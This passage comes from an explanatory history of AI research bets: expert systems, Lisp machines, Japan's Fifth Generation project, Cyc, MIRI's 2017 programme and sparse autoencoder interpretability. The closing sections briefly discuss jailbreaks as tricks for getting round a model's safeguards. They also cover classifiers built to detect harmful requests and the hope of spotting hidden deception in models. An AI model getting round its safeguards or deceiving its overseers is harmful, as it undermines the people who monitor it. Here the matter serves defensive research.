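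Customers found the work just as hard. IntelliCorp ran apprenticeships for people who bought its shell, but its own engineers built, or helped closely with, most of the successful systems. In the second half of 1985, services brought in half of Teknowledge's sales and software only a quarter. Investors had paid for a software business, which can sell another copy at almost no cost, but were getting a consulting business, which has to hire more people to do more work.

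### Brittleness and maintenance

Expert systems were also brittle, meaning that they gave unreliable answers to questions at or beyond the edge of their rules. Suppose the invented damp adviser meets a wall that is wet because a pipe has burst upstairs. Rule 1 does not apply, but if the wall has no waterproof layer and the soil outside is high, rules 2 and 3 still give

1 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35

The system would report some evidence that digging up the garden will help. It has no rule about pipes, and its rules give it no way to detect that such a rule is missing, whereas a person would notice the dripping ceiling.

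During the boom, insiders understood the cause of the problem. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik wrote in *Expert Systems* (1986) that most practical systems relied on ready-made tactics rather than first principles. More ambitious systems that reasoned in small steps were too slow for large real problems, so only researchers used them. Builders at the time therefore had to choose between a system fast enough to sell and one that might cope with the unexpected.

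Adding rules made a system less brittle but harder to maintain. A new rule can conflict with any existing one, and a system with n rules has n × (n − 1) / 2 pairs:

750 rules: about 281,000 pairs

6,200 rules: about 19.2 million pairs

Most pairs of rules never interact, but someone changing a rule has to know which ones do. Between 1980 and 1987, the number of rules in XCON grew by a factor of eight and the number of possible pairs by a factor of 68. Polit had already written that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Soloway and colleagues found that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming steadily harder to change. Digital was rewriting it in a new language to make maintenance easier, but because the company's products kept changing, it could never stop paying for maintenance.

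Neural networks, which most AI researchers then neglected, could acquire knowledge from examples instead of from experts. The expert system companies had little to offer a customer with plenty of data but no expert.

### The Lisp machines

At MIT, Richard Greenblatt and Tom Knight started designing a Lisp machine in 1974 because existing computers ran large Lisp programs badly. Their machine was remarkable for its time, with windows, a mouse and excellent programming tools. Greenblatt founded Lisp Machines Inc. and Knight joined Symbolics, so the laboratory's talent was soon divided between two companies selling much the same design.

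General-purpose chips improved too fast for both of them. Suppose, as an illustration, that a special machine runs Lisp five times as fast as an ordinary one, and that ordinary machines double in speed every eighteen months. They catch up with the original special machine in

1.5 × log₂ 5 ≈ 3.5 years

The maker of a specialized machine has to match that rate of improvement with far fewer customers to pay for it. Phillips reports that the price of a Symbolics machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years, and that by 1987 nearly everyone who wanted one had one. Knight still considered the Symbolics machine much more productive than Sun Microsystems' cheaper workstations, but the Sun workstations could also run Lisp and were easier to connect to customers' other computers. Lisp Machines Inc. filed for bankruptcy in April 1987 and Symbolics in January 1993.

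Phillips puts much of the blame on inexperienced managers who sold technology when customers wanted solutions. Bad management made things worse. Symbolics signed ten-year leases on offices it ended up not needing, and it once shipped machines that did not yet work in order to record the sales. But Knight thought the company would probably have struggled under better managers too.

The hardware, too, was only part of the problem. Teknowledge announced at the end of 1985 that it would abandon Lisp for C, which ran well on ordinary computers, and it already sold an expert-system shell for personal computers. It still lost $10 million on revenue of $14 million in 1988. Its customers still had to find the rules for their systems, even though they no longer needed special machines.

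Inference Corporation, which had few ties to the leading universities, did somewhat better. It had trouble winning DARPA contracts, so it sought commercial customers early. It built American Express a program that helped decide whether to approve credit card purchases, and Phillips reports that the project returned 45% to 67% a year from productivity savings alone. Government cuts later hurt Inference less than its better-connected rivals. This is only one case, but here the rivals' academic standing brought in contracts that hid how few commercial customers there were.

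### Business rules and the pioneers' defence

Expert systems had modest success at automating narrow, stable tasks. In the late 1980s, Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that IBM had 50 systems in use and the chemical company Du Pont had 200, with 2,000 expected by 1990. By then, even sophisticated systems were available on personal computers. Database companies such as Oracle later built rule processing into their products, and rules still help businesses make routine decisions. NASA's CLIPS, a rule system modelled on Inference's product, also spread widely.

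Adding knowledge to rule systems, one subject at a time, did not lead to general machine intelligence or produce the industry that investors had paid for. Douglas Lenat, one of Teknowledge's founders, thought such programs needed common sense and began writing it down by hand in a project called Cyc. The approach was unproductive by the goals of its most ambitious proponents, although XCON was well worth having.

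Several pioneers defended the work at the 2018 meeting. Mark Fox, a founder of Carnegie Group, argued that the technology had never disappeared, because engineers kept building it into other systems without using the old name. He described IBM's Watson, which won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, as a descendant of a 1970s speech recognition program in which separate sources of knowledge added hypotheses to a shared memory. He also distinguished expert systems, which use rules, from the broader class of knowledge-based systems, which may use any method.

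Fox is right that the techniques survived. But if the tradition includes any program that relies on knowledge, hardly any result could count against it, and the companies of the 1980s were mostly selling a narrower kind of program. Senator judges the techniques much as Fox does but still describes the period as one of disappointed expectations. He adds that writing knowledge down systematically was itself an overlooked benefit.

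Feigenbaum defended expert systems partly by changing their aim. After building several systems to match the best people in a field, his group found many uses for programs that were merely competent, and renamed its laboratory to refer to knowledge systems. He also stressed that a rule system can explain its conclusions. When he told a justice of California's supreme court how a neural network might explain a car crash, the justice answered that it would not do, because "Judges need stories." A chain of three rules easily provides a story, but the people who maintained XCON's 6,200 rules found its reasoning harder to follow.

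## Japan's Fifth Generation project and Cyc

While Digital's engineers struggled to maintain a few thousand rules, two other programmes tried to use logic and stored knowledge on a much larger scale. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which ran from 1982 to March 1993, built parallel computers designed for logical inference. In Cyc, an American project that began in 1984, people wrote statements by hand, one at a time, to try to give computers the common sense that expert systems lacked.

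### Fuchi's recruits

By the late 1970s Japanese computers were about as advanced as foreign ones, and the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) wanted a project to do original research instead of catching up. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reprints an account by Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's research managers. Between 1979 and 1981 about a hundred committee members held well over a hundred meetings. They considered supercomputers, workstations and databases before choosing a machine that would reason from stored knowledge. Better components had defined the earlier generations of computers, but the fifth was to work on a different principle.

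Kazuhiro Fuchi directed the research at a new institute, ICOT. He borrowed about 40 engineers and computer scientists, all under 35, from the leading computer companies for three years at a time. Michard (1992) reports that the institute later grew to about 200 people, including some foreign visitors. Fuchi and the ministry had chosen the direction before the recruits arrived, and the recruits came because their employers sent them. Even if Fuchi took the ablest people he could find, their presence was little evidence that the approach was promising.

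### Logic on a thousand processors

The Fifth Generation project used logic programming, which Alain Colmerauer in Marseille and Robert Kowalski in London had developed in the 1970s. A programmer enters facts and rules, and the computer works backwards from a question, as MYCIN did. Suppose the facts are that Ann is Ben's parent and Ben is Cleo's parent. The rule is that X is Z's grandparent if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. To find Cleo's grandparent, the computer applies the rule to the facts and arrives at Ann. Each application of a rule is a logical inference.

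ICOT's *Aim of the Project* described inference over stored knowledge as the central operation of future computing. Since a question may involve many facts and rules, many processors can in principle work on it at once. In October 1981, the planners announced that they aimed to build a prototype with 1,000 processors that would make between 100 million and 1 billion inferences per second. MITI paid the project's full cost, which *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) put at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million.

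The researchers began with Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, but it had no built-in way of doing several things at once. Kazunori Ueda, an ICOT researcher, designed a replacement called GHC. When several rules could apply, a GHC program commits to one and drops the rest. This makes it easier to divide the work among processors, but unlike Prolog, GHC doesn't automatically go back to try the alternatives. Furukawa considered GHC the project's most important achievement.

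His forecasts also give an idea of the speed the project reached. He expected a single circuit board to make about 20 million inferences per second by around 2000, which he put at a hundred times the speed of ICOT's parallel machine. One of that machine's processors, which filled a board, would then have made about 200,000 per second:

1,000 processors × 200,000 = 200 million inferences per second

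That is within the target range if no processor ever has to wait for another. Furukawa did not expect a machine to reach the top of the range, 1 billion, until about 2000.

### Software without users

Ehud Shapiro, an Israeli computer scientist whose programming language had influenced Ueda's, was one of the foreign specialists who evaluated the project in June 1992. Shapiro (1992) concluded in *Report* that ICOT had reached its technological goals. But he and other supporters had also hoped that by then logic programming would have proved superior beyond doubt and commercial uses would be well on their way, and neither had happened. He put much of the blame on the "artificial setup" in which ICOT's researchers wrote the applications, because he thought the people who needed the programs should develop them.

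In *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, Michard (1992) found the demonstrations well made but thought researchers elsewhere had done similar things on ordinary computers. ICOT's programs, which included a theorem prover and systems for legal reasoning and genetic data, showed that the machines worked, but potential users still needed a reason to buy one.

MITI decided to give the software away, but most of it ran only on ICOT's own machines. A version for ordinary Unix computers was good enough for learning the language but too slow for large programs. The makers of Lisp machines had faced a similar problem a few years earlier. Some reviewers thought the project had invested too much in hardware. A two-year follow-on project began in April 1993 to move the software to standard computers.

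Defenders of the project say that it was never meant to produce commercial results. *Japan's technology policy* (Nakamura and Shibuya, 1996) argues that the main aim was basic research for the benefit of the international community. Fuchi had taken a similar position during the project, telling Creative Computing in 1984 that anyone who wanted short-term benefits did not need a national project. But Shapiro's 1982 report had described the ultimate goal as integrated systems suitable for the major computer applications of the next decade. The project met its engineering target by building integrated systems, but it missed its larger purpose because those systems did not come to run the major applications of the 1990s.

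### Alarm abroad

Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation* in 1983, when ICOT was about a year old. They argued that knowledge-based programs would dominate computing by the 1990s and that the United States was in deep trouble unless it organised an effort comparable to Japan's. Phillips writes that Feigenbaum aimed to scare readers into action, but that fears of Japanese superiority proved unfounded. Feigenbaum's two expert system companies also gave him a financial interest in raising the alarm.

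Britain started the Alvey programme in 1983 with money from government and industry. Alvey renewed support for British AI research, which had been short of funds since a damning official report ten years earlier, and also funded work on chips, software engineering and speech. Michard thought that ESPRIT, the European Community's programme, was largely a political answer to Japan. American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), under Bobby Inman, a former head of the National Security Agency. The Pentagon began the Strategic Computing Initiative.

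The foreign governments behind these programmes were reacting to Japan's commitment and its reputation for making good electronics, not to results. ICOT was still in its first stage, on basic technology, and had produced no spin-offs by 1984. Michard recalled that policy-makers and industry had regarded logic programming and AI as "research toys" before the project gave them credibility. If he was right, European officials took logic programming seriously only after Japan had committed to it, even though it was largely a European invention.

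An observer who saw Japan, the United States, Britain and the European Community all spending money on similar research might have counted four votes for it. The invented figures from the first section, a likelihood ratio of 2 and starting odds of 1 to 4, give an idea of how much this could mislead:

four independent commitments: 1/4 × 2⁴ = 4, a probability of 80%

one commitment and three reactions to it: 1/4 × 2 = 1/2, a probability of 33%

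The truth was probably somewhere in between, because each country had its own advisers and none simply copied ICOT's plan. A government could also doubt that the Japanese would succeed and still sensibly fund a rival programme as insurance. Such funding would give others no new reason to believe in the approach.

### Priming the pump

MCC gave Lenat about ten years of funding for Cyc. He had become known at Stanford for AM, a 1976 program that started from 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 rules of thumb. It rediscovered prime numbers, among other things, and then stopped producing interesting results. Its successor, EURISKO, could also invent new rules of thumb. It helped Lenat win a national tournament for designing fleets of imaginary warships in 1981 and 1982. But he had to remove its bad rules every morning, and it too eventually stopped producing new ideas.

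Lenat concluded that people avoid this problem because they have an enormous amount of everyday knowledge to draw on. He thought expert systems were brittle because they lacked such knowledge, and he liked to tell the story of a medical program that diagnosed his rusty car with measles because he had reported reddish spots.

Lenat argued that a program can learn only what lies just beyond its existing knowledge, so it needs a great deal of knowledge before it can learn by reading. Books leave this knowledge out because writers assume that readers already have it. Lenat (1995) gives the examples that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. People would have to enter such statements by hand, which Lenat compared to priming a pump, until Cyc had enough knowledge to read on its own. Later, it would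 run its own experiments.

In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) agrees that AI needs a lot of built-in knowledge of the world, and says Aristotle and Leibniz would have recognised the method of writing it down as logic. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, supported Cyc when most researchers did not. Its staff, usually around 50 people, included many philosophers. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in the early years and later became a senior engineer at Google, told Stanford Magazine (*He Taught AI the Facts of Life*) that people considered the project "incredibly courageous, gutsy". That courage had little to do with whether the plan would work, but it may have attracted people who found ordinary academic projects too small.

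### A horse, a barn and a smile

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, by Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2023), explains how Cyc's staff decided what to enter. They took sentences such as "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" and asked what a reader must know to understand them. Here the reader must know that horses have heads and barns do not. The staff then generalized the statement as far as they could while keeping it usually true, in this case to "animals have heads", and translated it into Cyc's logical language.

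Another entry is that people love their children. In logic it becomes

(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

or, for any x and y, if x is a person and a parent of y, then x loves y. Lenat and Marcus use it to answer a question about someone who sees their daughter take her first step. Is that person smiling? The argument runs as follows:

1. A daughter is one's child, and people love their children, so the person loves her.
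2. People who see an event know who is doing what, so the person knows that she is walking for the first time.
3. A first step is a significant accomplishment.
4. Learning that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy.
5. People smile when something makes them happy, so the person is smiling.

To conclude that the person is smiling, Cyc assumes that they are not and derives a contradiction. It can then show every step, which is an advantage over a language model.

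The argument uses six general rules, and each of them has exceptions. If each holds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all six hold is

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

Lenat and Marcus mention arguments of a hundred steps. Even if each step is 99% likely to hold, the chance that they all hold is only 37%. To deal with this, Cyc collects arguments for and against each answer and gives priority to the more specific arguments. If most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most residents of Vitoria speak Basque, Cyc infers that a Spaniard in Vitoria probably speaks Basque.

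Speed was another difficulty. Lenat wanted a language that could express anything people say, including what one government hopes another will believe. A general theorem prover was far too slow for a language that rich, so the staff wrote special-purpose reasoners for particular kinds of problem, such as balancing chemical equations. Cyc had 20 of these in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. The general theorem prover remained as a last resort until around 2013, when Lenat's team quietly turned it off after noticing that it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the team asked human experts how they did it quickly and often wrote another reasoner based on the answer, so adding more general knowledge had not removed the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

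### Moving the date

In their first published plan, in 1985, Lenat and two colleagues proposed to encode 400 encyclopaedia articles by 1988 and 30,000 by 1993, and estimated that this would take about 150 person-years. They soon decided to encode what the articles left out instead. Lenat's forecasts of when Cyc would learn for itself changed several times:

| Year of forecast | What Lenat expected |
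|---|---|
| 1990 | Cyc knows enough to learn by reading by 1995 |
| 1995 | Cyc starts learning by reading and discovery within ten years |
| 2001 | Cyc knows as much as a typical person by 2007, and all that humanity knows by 2011 |

The 2001 forecast relied on volunteers entering knowledge over the internet, but they entered far fewer statements than Lenat had hoped. In 2016 he described Cyc as essentially done, although it still could not learn by reading. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes plans by a new company, Lucid, to sell a personal assistant and services for banks. Lucid was also helping the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies.

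Liu's *Cyc*, an obituary for the project published in April 2025, puts the total at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or about $7 per rule. Lenat and Marcus also give 2,000 person-years, about 13 times the estimate for the original plan. Liu concludes that Cyc failed to reach intellectual maturity and that secrecy and insularity made matters worse. By 2025 Cyc had missed every date in the table, and no evidence had emerged that it could learn as Lenat intended.

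### The defence of 2023

Lenat died in August 2023, a month after he and Marcus finished their paper. They argued that language models produce text that is plausible but not necessarily correct, and that a trustworthy AI needs explicit knowledge and reasoning steps that people can check. Some of their examples, such as ChatGPT's failure to work out whether Romeo dies in the play, come from models that are now long out of date. They proposed that Cyc check a language model's claims, and that the model translate English into Cyc's language. When the Cyc team asked GPT-3 to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, the result looked impressive until they noticed that it said the date, not the person, had touched the object.

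In one medical project, researchers used Cyc with databases that linked patients' genetic mutations to their diseases. Many of the links were coincidences, so Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain each one. In one case it traced a mutation through about ten steps to early osteoporosis. The chain implied that the patient should also have slightly raised vitamin D, which the researchers could check. This is a good use of explicit reasoning, though it does not require a machine that learns by reading.

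Lenat and Marcus also conceded that Cyc understood and produced English less well than ChatGPT. This undercut Lenat's argument, which he had made for decades, that a program could not learn from text without a large stock of hand-entered knowledge. Language models had learned from text without one, and they have improved a great deal since. They still make mistakes, and Cyc's explanations are easier to audit, but neither point shows that entering common sense by hand was a necessary first step.

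Guha credits Cyc with other by-products, including methods for reasoning at scale and for representing context, so that a statement can be true in one setting and false in another. He says techniques rooted in Cyc have affected most people's lives. He is well placed to know where the ideas were used, but he worked on Cyc, so he is not a neutral judge of their importance.

### Two endings

The Fifth Generation project was planned to last ten years, and MITI extended it by one. On 3 June 1992 ICOT held a closed evaluation workshop, chaired by Fuchi. According to ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992), the institute expected its foreign guests to be mainly scientists who had cooperated with the project and encouraged it. Shapiro, himself one of the speakers, called them the "Logic Programming Mafia" and compared the meeting to psychological warfare against the two MITI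 officials present, as one speaker after another praised the project and asked for ICOT to continue.

Wolfgang Bibel, a German logician, had discussed a shared vision of logic with Fuchi as early as 1979. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) judged the project an outstanding success, but added that an economist would have to call it a total failure so far because its economic impact was probably close to zero. He thought economic impact was the wrong test for basic research. ICOT published the reviewers' reports, including their complaints about hardware and applications. Because the project had an end date, the reviewers could compare a finished machine with the target announced in 1981, though this did not make them impartial. *Beyond the Fifth Generation* (Hendler, 1994) reports that by 1994 the belief that the project had failed was widespread in the United States.

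Cyc never underwent such a comparison. When MCC wound down, Lenat moved the project into a company, Cycorp, in 1995. Cycorp published little, and in 2015 Marcus himself and the computer scientist Ernest Davis complained that no systematic evaluation of Cyc had ever appeared. The company released part of the knowledge base publicly in 2001 but withdrew it in 2017. It stayed solvent by selling services to military and intelligence agencies, banks and hospitals. These customers could tell whether Cyc helped them search a database or find the right patients, but they had no reason to test whether it was closer to learning by itself.

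## AI alignment: MIRI's 2017 programme and sparse autoencoders

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems act as people intend, including systems that become more capable than their builders. Researchers work on training methods, tests for deception and ways to find out what happens inside a model.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, started an ambitious alignment programme in 2017, but its leaders lost faith in it three years later. Outsiders know even less about that work than about Cyc. A few years afterwards, many more researchers took up the sparse autoencoder, a tool for reading a model's internal activity, and published their experiments.

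### MIRI's 2017 directions

Developers build modern AI by gradient descent, showing a network many examples and repeatedly adjusting its numbers slightly to improve its outputs. Nobody designs the resulting mechanism, so it is hard to tell how it works or what it will do. In 2017 MIRI began looking for a different way to build AI, based on "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" and on forms of reasoning that people could follow.

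In its update for 2020, MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year on all its activities. The 2017 directions had been the largest of these. Nate Soares, its executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. They had also been moving too slowly, given how soon they thought very capable AI might arrive. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue parts of the programme.

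The statement is credible because leaders rarely benefit from declaring their own project a failure. But MIRI kept most of the work unpublished, so outsiders cannot check the statement or decide between Soares's three explanations. The update describes MIRI's "strong pool of talent" but does not list who worked on the 2017 directions, so the programme is a poor test of whether talent is a sign of a promising approach.

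Soares's verdict did not cover MIRI's separate work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what it means for something to have goals and make decisions. MIRI published some of this work and considered Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism its most interesting public results of the year.

### More concepts than neurons

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of alignment research, try to explain a trained network's behaviour from its internal parts. The obvious part to study is the neuron, a unit that combines its inputs into a single number, but many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean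 text.

They suspected superposition, which means that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. As an invented example, two neurons whose outputs can be positive or negative could store three concepts:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When one concept is active, the two outputs identify it. When all three are equally active, their contributions add up to (0, 0) and the information is lost. The scheme therefore works only if concepts are sparse, meaning few are active at once. It also makes single neurons hard to interpret, because the first neuron responds to all three concepts.

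Anthropic's team first tried to train models without superposition, but the neurons still responded to mixtures. Bricken and colleagues explain this with a calculation. Suppose that four equally common features each predict a different next word, and that a model has one neuron, which is either on or off. The model's loss, which measures how bad its predictions are, is

neuron on for feature A only: ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

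neuron on for features A and B: ln 2 ≈ 0.69

With a neuron that represents a single concept, the model can identify the right word a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three. With a mixed neuron it always guesses between two, which is better on average, so training favours the mixed neuron. The team decided to leave the model as it was and separate the concepts afterwards.

### The sparse autoencoder

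A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite another network's internal activity as a few active features out of many. It takes the list of neuron outputs, x, and calculates a strength for each of its features. It then multiplies each feature's direction (its own combination of neurons) by that strength and adds the results to get a reconstruction, x̂. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training objective, which is the average over many samples of

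loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

where z₁ to zₘ are the strengths of the m features, none of them negative. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises the use of features, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose λ is 0.1 and the same activity can be described in two ways. The first description uses five features, each at strength 1, and has no error, so its loss is 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The second uses one feature at strength 3 and has a squared error of 0.1, so its loss is 0.1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.4. Training favours the second description even though it is less accurate.

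The formula contains no term for meaning, but researchers hoped the features that gave the best score would also be the concepts the network used.

Bricken and colleagues tested this on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of the model's activity, and studied one set of 4,096 features closely. People could interpret many of the features, including some that responded to DNA sequences and legal language. The team argued that several features affected the model's output as their descriptions implied, and that no single neuron matched any of them.

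This was good evidence that the method could find something in a very small model, but it did not show that the method would work as well in large ones. The builders of expert systems had learned from their own early demonstrations that success on a small scale might not carry over to a larger one. The team had also looked for a simple measure of whether an autoencoder was working and had not found a satisfactory one.

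### The field's biggest bet

Anthropic soon applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its main models, and OpenAI applied them to GPT-4. Google DeepMind trained and released a large collection of them for its open Gemma models.

In July 2025 Robert Wiblin interviewed Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. Wiblin wrote in his summary that the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, and he called sparse autoencoders its biggest bet. Nanda put the field at a couple of hundred people. These figures cover all of mechanistic interpretability, so fewer people worked on autoencoders.

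Researchers had a serious reason to join, since listing the concepts active inside a model might let them detect deception that did not show in its answers. But the work was also unusually easy to start and pleasant to do. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their autoencoders in about twelve hours on a single graphics processor. Nanda mentioned good teaching material, quick feedback from experiments and problems he found "very pretty". He also called the subject "a bit of a nerd snipe", meaning that technical people find it hard to resist. These attractions would draw able people whether or not the approach could deliver.

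### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025 Nanda's team announced that it was giving basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tested whether autoencoders were better than simpler methods at a useful task, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. They used 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 from different sources for testing. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards, and the test used jailbreaks that were not in the training set. Others looked harmful but were innocent, such as a request to repeat an alarming text in capital letters.

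The simpler method was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's internal state by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. The team measured the chance that a detector would score a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the new ones.

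A probe that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training prompts. Probes that used about 20 features could, but they did clearly worse on the new prompts. The team had predicted the reverse, because it expected a probe built from a few meaningful features to ignore accidental patterns in the training data.

The autoencoders also lost information. A linear probe trained on the standard autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activity scored 0.048 lower on new prompts, but only 0.0018 lower on familiar ones. A test without new jailbreaks would therefore have missed most of the drop.

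The autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in the data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and similar clues before the final comparison. Otherwise the linear probe, the rival method, would probably have learned them and done worse on new prompts.

This experiment alone would not have made Smith and colleagues change direction. Harmful intent may be a vague idea that no small set of features captures, and they were no longer sure that even a perfect autoencoder should have won. But other groups had reported disappointing results on related tasks. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* says that its authors were "initially tricked by promising results" several times, but the advantage disappeared when they found a stronger method for comparison.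 They also say they had really wanted autoencoders to win, which makes their negative result more convincing. Smith and colleagues suspected that the field had put somewhat too much into the method.

### Features from random networks

Until then, much of the evidence for sparse autoencoders had come from interpretability scores. Researchers compute these by asking a language model to describe a feature from examples, then checking whether the description lets it predict where the feature will be active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) scored autoencoders trained on networks that had learned nothing. They took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the parameters with random numbers.

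In the largest model, the features from the random versions scored about as well as those from the trained one. As a control, the team gave the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word, and the scores fell nearly to chance. In the smaller models, features from the trained versions scored better, which agrees with what Bricken and colleagues had found in their one-layer model.

Text has its own structure, and a random network may preserve much of it. A feature that responds only to the word "river" is easy to describe even if the network has not learned what the word means. Heap and colleagues did find that the trained models' features depended less on single words in the later layers, while those of the random networks stayed simple. Autoencoders could therefore find something the models had learned in training, but the usual score did not measure it.

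*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such results to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that seemed to respond to social emotions. The standard analysis made so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance. The paper argues that interpretability researchers should test each explanation against specific alternatives.

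Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. They made 3,200 features in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and set each autoencoder to learn exactly 3,200 features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. But three types found only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all common ones, and the fourth found 43%.

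The team also trained autoencoders on a real language model while keeping part of each one random, and compared them with normal ones.

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the model's activity | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

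The similarity is weaker evidence against the method than it looks, because in the mildest version each feature's direction could move up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves considerable room for learning. The table shows that the tests are poor at telling good features from bad ones, not that the features are meaningless. High scores on the tests were therefore always weak evidence for the method.

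### Back to neurons

The argument for autoencoders also assumed that neurons themselves were unreadable, and several groups challenged this in 2026. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with autoencoder features as explanations of a grammatical skill. The open model Llama 3.1 8B had to continue phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like" with a verb that agreed with "athlete". The test had four steps:

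1. Estimate how much each neuron affects the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one.
2. Keep the neurons with the largest effects and set all the others to their average outputs.
3. Check whether the model still prefers the right verb.
4. Do the reverse, setting only the chosen neurons to their averages, and check whether the preference disappears.

About 200 neurons were enough to pass both checks almost perfectly, roughly the same as the number of autoencoder features needed. Earlier comparisons had used each layer's output, which mixes the signals from its neurons. Using the neurons' own outputs instead made the necessary set about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating their effects closed the remaining gap with the autoencoder features. Verb agreement is a narrow skill, but the team also traced how the model gets from a city to its state and then to the state's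 capital. Anthropic researchers had studied that example with transcoders, which are closely related to sparse autoencoders.

In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went much further, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition, including a circuit he helped find in 2019. The circuit seemed to show an image network storing its representation of a car across neurons for dogs, but he now says that no later part of the network uses that combination of neurons.

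He estimates that in one large open language model about 90% of neurons have a single main function, counting positive and negative outputs separately. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and he does not yet understand 2% to 4%. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an earlier model. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

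The estimate depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He treats such growth as a single job with offshoots. This is reasonable here, but a determined observer could connect almost any two topics through enough steps. Cammarata concedes that the percentages change with the threshold and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

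In November, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) reported more measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They set the weakest 92.2% of neuron outputs to zero in a model with 35 billion parameters, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. Using short written descriptions of neurons, another model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though, because a description that mentions Colorado, for example, rules out most of it. The researchers also accept that some neurons do respond to unrelated topics.

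inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed for each word or piece of a word fell from 37.9% in the smallest version to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has far more neurons, so the number needed rose about twentyfold. Anyone who wants to explain a large model's behaviour neuron by neuron will therefore have more to explain, even if each neuron is clear.

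Shone and Dunlap (2026) did similar work in Anthropic's fellowship programme, reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it, and found that it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One of their neurons adds the name John both for the author of a Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron does the same thing each time, so counting only what activates it would overstate how many unrelated purposes it serves. The 1% figure covers only concepts contributed at the same time, so it gives little information about how many different purposes a neuron serves over time.

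If individual neurons were easy to interpret, that would remove the main reason for training autoencoders on them, as Bricken and colleagues did in 2023. Autoencoders might still be needed for the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. Google DeepMind, Heap and colleagues, and Korznikov and colleagues all trained theirs there. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream, where saving space matters more.

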